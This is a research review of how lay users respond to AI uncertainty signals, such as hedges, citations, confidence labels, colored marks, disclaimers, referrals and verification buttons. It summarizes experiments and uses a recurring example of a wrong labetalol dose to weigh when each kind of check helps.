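Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested how evidence affects people's ratings of claims about shoppers' behavior on a website. In their system, hovering over a claim such as "31.3% abandoned their carts" opens a panel showing that 67.3% of visitors added an item and 36% reached checkout, a difference of 31.3%. In the experiments, the panel was always open. Ninety people whose work involved data rated ten correct claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3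 (very accurate). Their ratings averaged 0.93 with no evidence, 2.55 with the panel and 2.44 with the computer code behind the claims.

The code raised ratings almost as much as the readable panel did, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw the code had no coding experience or were beginners. Some of them were probably reassured by evidence they could not check, much as Ding's participants were by random citations.

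A second experiment with 90 new participants included four wrong claims among the ten. This time only the readable evidence helped. People rated the wrong claims as less accurate when they saw the panel than when they saw code or no evidence. However, the system also marked wrong claims in red and highlighted the conflicting number, so the experiment tested evidence together with a verdict. People might have been just as convinced if the system had wrongly marked a correct claim in red.

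A hedge can also give people a reason to open a source. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions with answers from a chatbot. Half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure", and half of the citations led to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

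The pilot had only six participants, so it is little more than a demonstration. Its figures also imply something odd, that people accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only 62% of those with a matching source they hadn't opened. The pilot doesn't report whether the extra checks led to more right answers. Half of the chatbot's answers were correct whether or not the source matched, so people who rejected an answer because its citation didn't match would often have rejected a correct one.

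Still, combining a citation with a hedge makes sense for a lay user, who needs the hedge as a reason to check the claim and the citation as a place to check it.

### When a link works as a check

A link to the drug's label can let a patient check the starting dose of labetalol. The label doesn't depend on the model's memory, it gives a definite figure, and anyone can see that 100 mg differs from 500 mg. The check is easier if the assistant displays the label's sentence next to the dose, so the patient doesn't have to search a long document. Software should copy this sentence directly from the label, because a paraphrase by the model could repeat the error.

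The same link would be much less useful beside the sentence "This dizziness is probably harmless." The label lists dizziness as a side effect but doesn't show whether a particular patient's dizziness is harmless. The link mainly makes the claim look authoritative, which may reassure the patient anyway. An appointment or a phone call would be a better check.

A link also fails as a check when the source contains the same error as the answer. If the assistant took the 500 mg dose from a bad web page, the citation fully supports the claim, and a patient who opens the page will trust the wrong dose more than before. A second source helps only if its author didn't copy the figure from the first.

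Developers could use software that checks whether sources support claims to decide which links to highlight. If a drug label doesn't support the dose it is cited for, the assistant can correct the dose or mark the conflict for the patient. When an answer has nine links that look alike, the patient can't tell that the second one matters most. Marking that link would warn them that the dose may be wrong, but the experiments with quizzes and shopping data can't be used to estimate how many patients would then take the right amount.

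## How lay users respond to stated uncertainty

A hedge, a percentage or a colored mark can prompt a patient to open the link beside a labetalol dose, if the patient notices the signal and believes it. Researchers have tested such signals on people who couldn't judge the answers for themselves. In one experiment, the signals doubled the share of correct decisions. In others, they had no measurable effect or made people agree with the assistant more often.

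### "I'm not sure" on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later worked on the Theta quiz, tested hedges in AI answers in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 US crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could open the linked sources, search the web or use any other resource.

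One group saw no AI answers, and another saw answers with no hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final answers right |
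| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answers | 67.0% | 11.5% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 59.9% | 11.3% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 52.2% | 9.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | – | – | 74.2% |

The last column comes from a separate statistical model, so it isn't exactly the average implied by the other two. First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy by about nine points. Both changes were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by amounts small enough to be chance.

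Even a random warning helped. People who saw plain answers accepted two thirds of the wrong ones, so almost any added doubt was likely to be useful, and people who doubted an answer could look it up. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

People without AI did best only because the AI was wrong half the time. If participants had reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, about 83% of their final answers would have been right when it answered plainly and 86% when it hedged in the first person, compared with 77% for people without AI.

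The advantage of the first-person wording came mostly from answers without a hedge. When wrong answers began with a hedge, people accepted 48.0% of them in the first-person group and 52.0% in the impersonal group. When wrong answers had no hedge, people accepted 56.4% in the first-person group and 67.2% in the impersonal group. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" seem to have made people warier of everything the assistant wrote.

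Participants' explanations fit this reading. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system, rating their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw plain answers. A company might hesitate to adopt wording that makes its users more accurate but less willing to return.

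### Errors avoided and right answers lost

First-person hedges cut overreliance by 14.8 points and underreliance by 1.7 points compared with plain answers. This comparison overstates the effect of a single hedge because it includes the unhedged answers that people also began to doubt. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group gives a closer estimate.

| Hedge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with hedge | Right answers rejected, without and with hedge |
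| --- | --- | --- |
| First-person | 56.4% → 48.0% | 7.8% → 10.8% |
| Impersonal | 67.2% → 52.0% | 5.2% → 16.9% |

Both hedges reduced overreliance by more than they raised underreliance. The first-person hedge prevented 8.4 errors per 100 wrong answers and cost 3.0 right ones per 100 right answers. For the impersonal hedge the figures are 15.2 and 11.7. (These are calculated from the accuracy rates in the text of Kim and colleagues; the description of one figure gives a slightly different rate, which would raise the first-person cost to 3.7.)

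Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many flagged answers are wrong. If w is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, the net gain from first-person hedges, per 100 flagged answers, is:

8.4 × w − 3.0 × (1 − w)

The table shows how this applies to the experiment, where half of the hedged answers were wrong, and to the two deployments in the invented example from the first section.

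| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the experiment) | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| 44% (older model) | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| 12.5% (better model) | −1.6 | −8.3 |

A first-person hedge makes users more accurate when more than about 26% of the answers that carry it are wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. Putting "It's not clear, but" in front of answers that are mostly right would make users less accurate.

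The calculation is rough because the split by correctness was exploratory and there were only eight questions in total. People who kept seeing false alarms might also stop reacting to hedges, which would shrink both the losses and the gains.

### Wording that follows the model's confidence

When an assistant hedges at random, much of the doubt it creates doesn't help users spot errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested wording that varied with the model's confidence. They showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and compared people's confidence in the answers with the model's.

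People who read the model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The crowdworkers who read Band and colleagues' linguistically calibrated paragraphs, described earlier, also had a better idea of when they might be wrong. Both studies measured what people believed about an answer after reading it, but not whether doubtful readers then checked the answer and found the right one.

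The effect of length is awkward for developers because correct, useful detail can also lead users to trust an error. A careful reply about labetalol might explain what the drug does, how doctors adjust the dose and what an overdose looks like, but give the wrong starting dose. The accurate explanations could make the patient more confident in that dose.

### Red marks on a doubtful number

The largest improvement in decisions comes from a study of car buying, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). Participants had to choose the sport utility vehicle with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, they used either an ordinary search engine or a language model. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 93% of the search engine group chose the right vehicle, compared with 47% of the language model group. The two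 groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

The second experiment gave 120 crowdworkers the same kind of task with a language model, GPT-3. One group saw plain text. For the second group, software colored a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less when writing it. For the third, the software also colored the other measurements green. The researchers made the first two comparisons easy and arranged for the model's first reply on the third to be unreliable.

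On the third comparison, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colors. Guessing between the two vehicles would be right 50% of the time, so the plain answers made people do much worse than chance, while the marks raised their accuracy to slightly above it.

The colored marks worked by prompting people to ask another question. Of the 19 people who saw plain text and began by asking the model for a direct comparison, only two asked a meaningful follow-up on either the second or the third task. In the groups with colored marks, 24 people who began the same way made five follow-up queries on the second task, where the answer was right, and 31 made 15 on the third, where it was wrong. Most of the extra checking therefore happened where people needed it.

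The setup was unusually favorable to the flag, though. Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so anyone who asked again got the right figures. But a patient who asks an assistant for the labetalol dose a second time may well get the same wrong answer of 500 mg.

### Uncertainty for a word, a step or a whole answer

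Much less happened when the checking was hard. Villavicencio and colleagues used medical questions like those in the hedging experiment, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and divided their 192 participants equally among four displays:

- no uncertainty information;
- a bar beside the whole answer, showing how uncertain the model said it was;
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty figure on each;
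- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The text of the answers was the same in all four groups.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final answers right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.7% | 17.3% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 55.1% | 23.4% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 51.9% | 18.0% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 57.3% | 11.4% | 64.8% |

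The acceptance and rejection rates are from the paper's text. Its results table gives different figures, such as an acceptance rate of 47.2% instead of 51.7% for wrong answers with no display. The differences in accuracy were not significant.

Word-level shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted more right and wrong answers by similar amounts, so they were no more accurate. A developer who looked only at the right answers would have thought the shading worked. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people, which is plausible because shading a few words in red leaves most of the text looking safe. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

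Li and Aral, by contrast, found that highlighting uncertainty made people less willing to trust AI search results, whether the confidence shown was high or low, so coloring text does not have a consistent effect.

The step-by-step diagram from the first section reduced checking but not agreement. Link clicks fell from 0.557 to 0.318 per question, and web searches fell from 0.342 to 0.247. Twelve of the 48 people who saw the diagram did no checking, compared with five in the whole-answer bar group and four in the shading group. One of the twelve said the tool had summarized all the key information. The diagram described the model's assessment of its own reasoning, and people seem to have treated that as a check on the answer.

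Still, people who saw the diagram searched the web more than twice as often when the answer was wrong (0.339) as when it was right (0.157). Among people given no uncertainty information, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. So some of the checks that people skipped because of the diagram were unnecessary. But searching more often when the answer was wrong did not make people more accurate, presumably because the questions were still hard to answer after a search.

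### "High confidence" on a screenshot

People say they want to know when an assistant is unsure. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly, and 79% rated this as important for health or medical advice. The figure was 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-playing and games. Most people also reported checking answers at least sometimes, although only 14 of the 1,000 said they always did. They mainly searched online or looked at the sources provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

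The same researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 people, which included the two labetalol replies, to test what happens when a chatbot states its confidence without being asked. Some participants saw a label or speech bubble expressing high or low confidence, some saw a confidence level of 85% or 30%, and some saw source icons with a sentence such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". Others saw only source icons or no indicator. Each person studied one screenshot for at least 30 seconds and then rated it.

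The researchers marked replies as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were correct. People gave the high-confidence replies an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and the low-confidence replies 3.62. This difference of 0.15 points is statistically reliable in a sample this large but tiny in practice. It is about the same size as the difference in average ratings between correct and incorrect replies.

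The experiment shows how far a label can shift a first impression in either direction. For example, a "high confidence" label on the 500 mg dose would shift it the wrong way. Because the labels were unrelated to correctness, the experiment can't show whether accurate labels would help people.

After these ratings, participants learned whether the reply had been right. The type of indicator had a small effect on trust before they learned this, with plain labels and source icons scoring above percentages, but no significant effect afterward. People who know an answer is wrong have little use for a label showing how likely it was to be wrong, but the labetalol patient has to decide without knowing whether the answer is right.

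Eight interviews, with people aged 16 to 29, help explain why the labels had so little effect. The participants all wanted to see the assistant's confidence but disagreed about what it meant. Suppose the wrong labetalol reply carries the figure 85%. Depending on the reader, this could mean that:

- the dose has an 85% chance of being right;
- 85% of the statements in the reply are accurate;
- 85% of the reply comes from the cited source;
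- the system has already checked the answer and found it sound.

Only the first reading matches what researchers mean by calibrated confidence. A patient who takes the second might assume that the error lies in some minor detail, and one who takes the last would see no reason to check. Several people switched between readings during a single interview. Most preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, so percentages may also give a false sense that everyone agrees on what they mean.

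### Why the same kind of warning has different effects

The experiments differ in how well the flag tracked errors and in what it took to resolve a doubt.

| Experiment | Did the flag track errors? | What a check required | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Yes, by design | One more query | Right decisions rose from 26% to 53–58% |
| Kim and colleagues | No, random | Research on a hard medical question | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% with first-person hedges |
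| Villavicencio and colleagues | Uncertain, from the model's own estimates | Research on a hard medical question | No significant change in accuracy |
| Warren and colleagues | No, unrelated to correctness | No check measured | Ratings moved by 0.15 points out of 5 |

The car shoppers had two advantages, marks that pointed to the wrong number and a second query that corrected it. In the medical experiment with four displays, the researchers deliberately left the model's estimates unadjusted, including overconfident ones. Participants noticed that the stated certainty didn't always match the quality of the answers. A more accurate signal might have helped more, but people would still have had to find the right answer to a difficult question.

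Signal quality can't be the whole explanation, since random first-person hedges raised accuracy. Those hedges were blunt and came at the start of the answer, in place of "Yes" or "No", so readers couldn't miss them and didn't need to know what a percentage measures. The step diagram was far more informative, but people had to interpret several numbers at once.

The effect of a warning also depends on how skeptical people already are. People who saw plain answers accepted 67.0% of the wrong ones in the 2023 hedging experiment, but only 51.7% in the later experiment with four displays. The questions were similar, so there was less misplaced trust for a warning to remove in the later experiment. One reason may be that people had become more familiar with AI mistakes. Another is that the later experiment admitted only people with a university degree and gave them a search panel.

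Stakes affect how people judge an answer, but it is less clear that they make a flag more effective. In the screenshot experiment, people rated medical replies as less accurate than those about gardening or mathematics, whatever the label. The effect of high versus low confidence labels on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics, so this test does not support Warren and colleagues' suggestion that the labels had weaker effects on medical topics.

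The participants in these studies had little at stake. The car shoppers received a flat $5 whether or not they chose correctly, and the people who rated screenshots made no decisions. A patient about to take a tablet has more reason to act on "I'm not sure", but may also have more reason to want a quick answer. Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own.

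### What earlier answers do to the next warning

How people interpret a hedge also depends partly on the assistant's other answers. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but not the answer, so they could judge the reply only by its wording and their own knowledge of the topic. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for no points.

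Fifty people played with two agents on the same geography questions. Both agents often used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure". Otherwise, one sounded certain and the other doubtful.

| Phrase | Relied on, usually certain agent | Relied on, usually doubtful agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 95.2% | – |
| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Doubtful | – | 9.6% |

People relied on the same moderate phrases more when they came from the agent that usually expressed doubt, by 5 percentage points. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, while its table gives different figures with the same gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's..." the difference was 20%. The phrase sounds like an endorsement when the agent's other answers are guesses, but like a warning when they are stated with certainty.

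Even if a developer used a fixed table to translate confidence into words, so that "I'm pretty sure" always meant 70% confidence, readers would still treat the phrase differently depending on what else they had seen. If an assistant answered a patient's first ten questions hesitantly, "I'm pretty sure the starting dose is 500 mg" could sound like the one answer to trust.

The hedging experiment seems to conflict with the previous result, since "I'm not sure" on some answers made people more doubtful of the rest. Both results can be true, because people may think less of an assistant that often sounds unsure and still treat its more confident statements as its best. The trivia players rated the doubtful agent as less competent than the other agent (2.45 out of 5 against 3.35), and only 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the other.

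People's reliance on hedged answers also depended on the question's subject and the assistant's greeting, neither of which indicated whether a particular answer was right. Zhou and colleagues found that players relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics questions and 49.6% for law questions. Opening a reply with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by about 3%.

Confident mistakes can do longer-lasting damage to trust. In the screenshot experiment, trust rose by 0.45 points out of 5 when people learned that a reply was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned it was wrong. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell most after wrong replies labeled as high confidence, partly because trust in replies with that label had started slightly higher. One interviewee said a confident error would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

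Such a fall helps if it leads people to check the next high-confidence answer, but not if they start ignoring every confidence label, since the labels may be accurate most of the time. In two earlier studies that Zhou and colleagues cite, one of them *Relying on the Unreliable*, people who had used an overconfident system still misjudged when to rely on it after its stated confidence had become accurate. Users may therefore take time to adjust after a company fixes its assistant's calibration.

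People may also stop noticing a flag because they see it so often. The experiments described here are too short to test this. The screenshot study showed each person one reply, the car shoppers made three decisions, and the medical studies used eight questions each. Even the trivia games, with 60 or 90 questions, took a single sitting. In the first section's example with the better model, seven flags in eight were false alarms, and people may respond differently to the hundredth such flag than to the fourth.

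### Hedges in everyday conversations

Records of real conversations suggest that hedges make only a slight difference to what users write next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs, each an assistant's reply and the user's next message, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A language model sorted the users' messages into three main kinds: those that accepted the reply by carrying on, those that checked it by asking for a source or confirmation, and those that disputed it. They excluded messages that didn't respond to a checkable claim, which left 368,644 pairs. Users checked or disputed the reply in 28.7% of these.

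Relative to acceptances, users checked replies that expressed uncertainty 1.10 times as often as other replies. If they checked 10 plain replies for every 100 they accepted, they would check about 11 hedged replies for every 100 accepted. Challenges rose less, with a ratio of 1.04. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedged replies drew slightly more checks but fewer challenges, possibly because hedging leads users to ask a question instead of objecting.

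The link isn't necessarily causal. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, and difficult questions may prompt more follow-up whether or not the reply contains a hedge. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the model, the length of the reply and its place in the conversation, but not for the question's difficulty. The records also don't include the checks that would matter most to the labetalol patient, such as opening the drug's label or phoning a pharmacist. Someone who did either and then continued the conversation would count as having accepted the reply.

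In ordinary use, hedges are often too common to make any one answer stand out. Grok, xAI's chatbot, used some language of uncertainty in 62% of its replies. This count came from software that searched for set phrases, so it includes hedges unrelated to the main claim.

Checking was concentrated in certain conversations. A user who had just checked or challenged a reply was 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so again at the next opportunity than one who had accepted it. Most of that gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the estimated gap ranged from −2.9 to +7.6 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. Some users, or some tasks, involve constant questioning while others involve almost none, and a slightly better hedge is unlikely to change that.

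All of these conversations were in English, and the experiments with hedges, colors and labels recruited people in the United States. Kim and colleagues warn that readers in other languages and cultures may interpret uncertainty differently. Their own result is a reason for caution, because it depended on the difference between "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear". Spanish can express the first person through the verb alone, and Japanese often leaves the subject out. Developers therefore can't assume that a word-for-word translation of an English hedge will make Spanish or Japanese speakers equally wary of an answer.

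## Disclaimers, advice to check and built-in checking tools

A hedge gives the labetalol patient a reason to doubt the dose, but the patient may not know what to do next. An assistant can also recommend a check or do one itself. Developers use five kinds of text and tools for this.

| Type | Example | What the patient can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under every chat | Remember that some answers are wrong |
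| Disclaimer inside an answer | "I'm an AI and can't give medical advice" | Be more cautious about this reply |
| Specific advice to check | "Compare the starting dose with the dosage section of the label" | Check one figure in one place |
| Referral | "Ask a pharmacist before your first tablet" | Pass the question to an expert |
| Checking tool | A button that looks for evidence behind the reply | Get a verdict without doing the search |

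### Notices that never change

*AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's standing notice from January 2026: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Such a notice can't help with a particular answer, because it appears on every reply, right or wrong. In the first section's formula for the share of deserved flags, h and f therefore both equal 1, and the formula reduces to e, the overall error rate. If 10% of answers are wrong, then 10% of the answers with a notice are wrong, and the patient knows no more about the 500 mg dose after reading the notice.

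A new user who thinks the assistant is always right can learn something from the notice the first time they read it, but not after that. A disclaimer that appears in every medical reply has the same weakness.

Greussing and colleagues had 508 people read a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and showed some of them a disclaimer that the chatbot's training data were uncertain. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more.

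Metzger and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*. Telling people beforehand that a chatbot might be wrong did not change their trust in it, while an authoritative writing style raised it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite this study as evidence that disclaimers reduce excessive trust, but its abstract reports no such effect.

Both studies measured opinions, so a notice might still prompt people to check. Knor, Reiss and colleagues tested this in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (2026) with a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to situations that differ in several features at once. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to verify, and could make them less critical of the results.

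One reason may be that checking is largely a habit. Yazan (2026) found that whether people verified an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer itself. Some people checked regardless of the context, and others trusted the chatbot by default. The first group doesn't need a general notice, and the second can easily ignore it.

The best result for a repeated disclaimer comes from a university course on databases. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024) gave 199 students access to a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment. For half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a warning such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The students answered the first question alone, then could revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor handled this question badly, and the average score fell by 0.10 out of 1. Students who saw disclaimers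 lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The disclaimers didn't identify which replies were wrong, so they probably worked by making students warier of all of them. That helps when the tutor is mostly wrong, but it could lower students' marks when the tutor is mostly right. Bo and colleagues also warn that the effect may wear off. Some students didn't want to be responsible for checking replies, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility.

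### Fewer medical disclaimers

Explicit medical disclaimers have become rare in some models' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 common patient questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

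The size of the decline depends heavily on the choice of models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In the 2024 group, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers, while the other eight models averaged about 1.3%. Disclaimers on questions about medicines had little room to decline, since GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in just 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

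Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but deliberately left out suggestions to consult a physician, so the study also doesn't show that assistants have stopped sending people to doctors. For the labetalol patient, a suggestion to consult a physician is more useful than a disclaimer, because the patient at least learns whom to ask.

Disclaimers remain common for some kinds of question. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports frequent disclaimers in answers about homeopathic remedies, but their use varied by chatbot and date in ways the patients' complaints didn't explain. A patient who gets a warning one week and none the next might wrongly assume the second answer is safer.

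Sharma and colleagues want developers to make disclaimers mandatory in all medical replies and adapt them to the seriousness of the case. Adapting them matters more than requiring them, because a fixed sentence in every reply would be another standing notice. Some older models adapted their disclaimers when they interpreted images. GPT-4 Turbo included disclaimers in 34% of its replies about mammograms, but in 52% of those about the most suspicious ones. Such a disclaimer indicates how serious the finding may be, but not whether the model has misread the image.

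It is unclear whether disclaimers lead people to seek a second opinion. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 short medical conversations and found mixed results. The study can't isolate a disclaimer's effect on behavior because it didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, and it asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did.

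### Referrals that can be wrong too

A referral is medical advice, and the assistant or the patient can get it wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what the condition might be and what level of care it needed, from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice.

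| | Relevant condition identified | Right level of care chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Part of the problem lay in the conversations, 30 of which the researchers read. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information in return.

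"See a doctor" would not have been enough for these participants, because they had to decide how soon and where. A useful referral for someone who feels faint on labetalol would distinguish symptoms that need an ambulance from those that can wait for the next appointment. The assistant may also have to ask about those symptoms, since patients don't always know which ones to mention. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones probably choose the level of care more accurately, but that won't help if the patient leaves out an important symptom such as chest pain.

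### When a check is worth recommending

An assistant that recommends checking everything is as uninformative as a standing notice. It could instead recommend a check only when the expected harm from an error exceeds the cost of the check:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a check

The example below measures every cost in minutes of the user's time. All the figures are invented.

| | Oven temperature for banana bread | Starting dose of labetalol |
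| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of error | 10% | 2% |
| Cost of an error | 20 minutes (a poor loaf) | 5,000 minutes (a fall and a hospital stay) |
| Expected loss | 2 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Cost of a check | 3 minutes (find another recipe) | 15 minutes (phone a pharmacist) |
| Recommend a check? | No | Yes |
| Chance of error that would justify a check | Above 15% | Above 0.3% |

The model is five times as likely to be wrong about the recipe as about the dose, but only the dose is worth checking. A confidence flag that marked every answer with at least a 5% chance of error would mark the recipe and leave the dose unmarked.

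However, few models can be sure enough of a dose to meet the 0.3% threshold, so the rule would recommend a check on nearly every dosage answer. The advice would then reflect the stakes and no longer help the patient tell a doubtful dose from a reliable one. It would still be more useful than a standing notice because it specifies which figure to check and where.

The model's confidence can still determine which check to recommend. Suppose that reading the label takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, while phoning a pharmacist takes 15 minutes and catches 95%. The benefit of each check is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost:

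- At a 2% chance of error, the label saves 0.6 × 100 − 2 = 58 minutes and the pharmacist saves 0.95 × 100 − 15 = 80.
- At a 0.5% chance of error, the label saves 0.6 × 25 − 2 = 13 minutes and the pharmacist saves about 9.

The phone call becomes the better choice once the chance of error reaches about 0.7%. To apply this rule, a model would have to distinguish 98% confidence from 99.5%, which is hard for models that mostly state a few stock percentages. The rule should also account for how each check affects the user's response to the next warning, because users who check many correct answers may stop checking.

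People already weigh checks in roughly this way. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 daily users of AI read long answers on unfamiliar topics. The participants preferred to search for names and dates, which they could check quickly. They tended to leave a doubt unresolved when it mattered little or would take too much effort. But a lay user may not know how much harm a wrong dose could do, so the assistant has to tell them.

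### Training for selective advice

A developer could train a model to follow the rule with the same kind of loop that trains stated confidence. Each question would have a known answer and its own penalties for an error and for a check. A wrong answer without advice to check would receive the error penalty, while any answer with that advice would receive only the checking penalty. The model would then score highest by following the rule. The developer would also have to reward right answers, since otherwise right and wrong answers with advice would score the same.

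Guo and colleagues' rewards for the doubt marker, described in the section on stated confidence, already have this form. Writing the marker lowered the model's reward by 1.5 points when its answer was right and raised it by 2 points when its answer was wrong. If p is the chance of error, the marker raises the expected reward when 2p > 1.5(1 − p), which is when p is above about 43%. For a drug dose, a developer would have to raise the penalty for an unmarked error until this threshold fell below 1%.

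Many health questions have no single right answer, so developers can grade replies against a rubric instead. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model grades each reply against these criteria, which add or subtract points when met. Some conversations test whether the assistant sends people to urgent care when, and only when, they need it.

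In an invented example, one patient has fainted after the first tablet, and the rubric gives 8 points for sending them to urgent care. Another feels slightly dizzy on standing up, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising them to stand up slowly and mention it to their doctor, but subtracts 6 for sending them to urgent care. A model that sends both patients to urgent care scores 2 points, while one that advises each correctly scores 13. Training on these scores would discourage automatic referrals as well as missed ones.

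No one has yet tested this kind of training with lay users. A rubric grades the text of a referral, and the cost rule assumes that the patient will follow the advice. The experiments with disclaimers used fixed texts or prompted a model to add a warning to every reply, so they can't show whether people would check more of the answers that need checking if a model had learned when to recommend a check.

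### A button that checks the answer

A checking tool spares the user the search. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false information from what they presented as a new AI health assistant, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The assistant was more or less conversational and came in four versions:

- no verification option;
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
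- a button that people could click to see whether evidence backed the reply;
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before they could continue.

McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that an icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half clicked when they had the option, whereas people click a source in an AI summary in only 1% of Google visits. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, and the check worked against this effect.

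People who clicked the optional button may have been suspicious already, so their lower trust can't be attributed to the check alone. The required button avoids this problem because everyone has to click it. But all the information was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether a button would help people keep trusting a dose that is correct. Like a citation, the button fails if it relies on the same bad source as the assistant.

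Requiring a click on every reply would soon annoy people who mostly ask about recipes and films. Under the cost rule, a developer could require the click for replies about drug doses and leave it optional elsewhere.

### Choosing what to check in a long answer

Checking all 40 claims in a long reply may take an hour. Mei and colleagues built U-Lens to help users choose which parts to check. It picks out words, sentences, passages and relations between facts that might be wrong. For most of these, a small statistical model estimates the chance that the text is correct from signals such as token probabilities. The model was built and tested with 7,059 labeled examples. U-Lens ranks the doubtful items, explains what might be wrong with each, suggests how to check it, and estimates the effort required.

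Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tested it by preparing AI-written background material for a teammate. They could make five checks per text. For comparison, they did the same task with a simpler display that used the same statistical model to label each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
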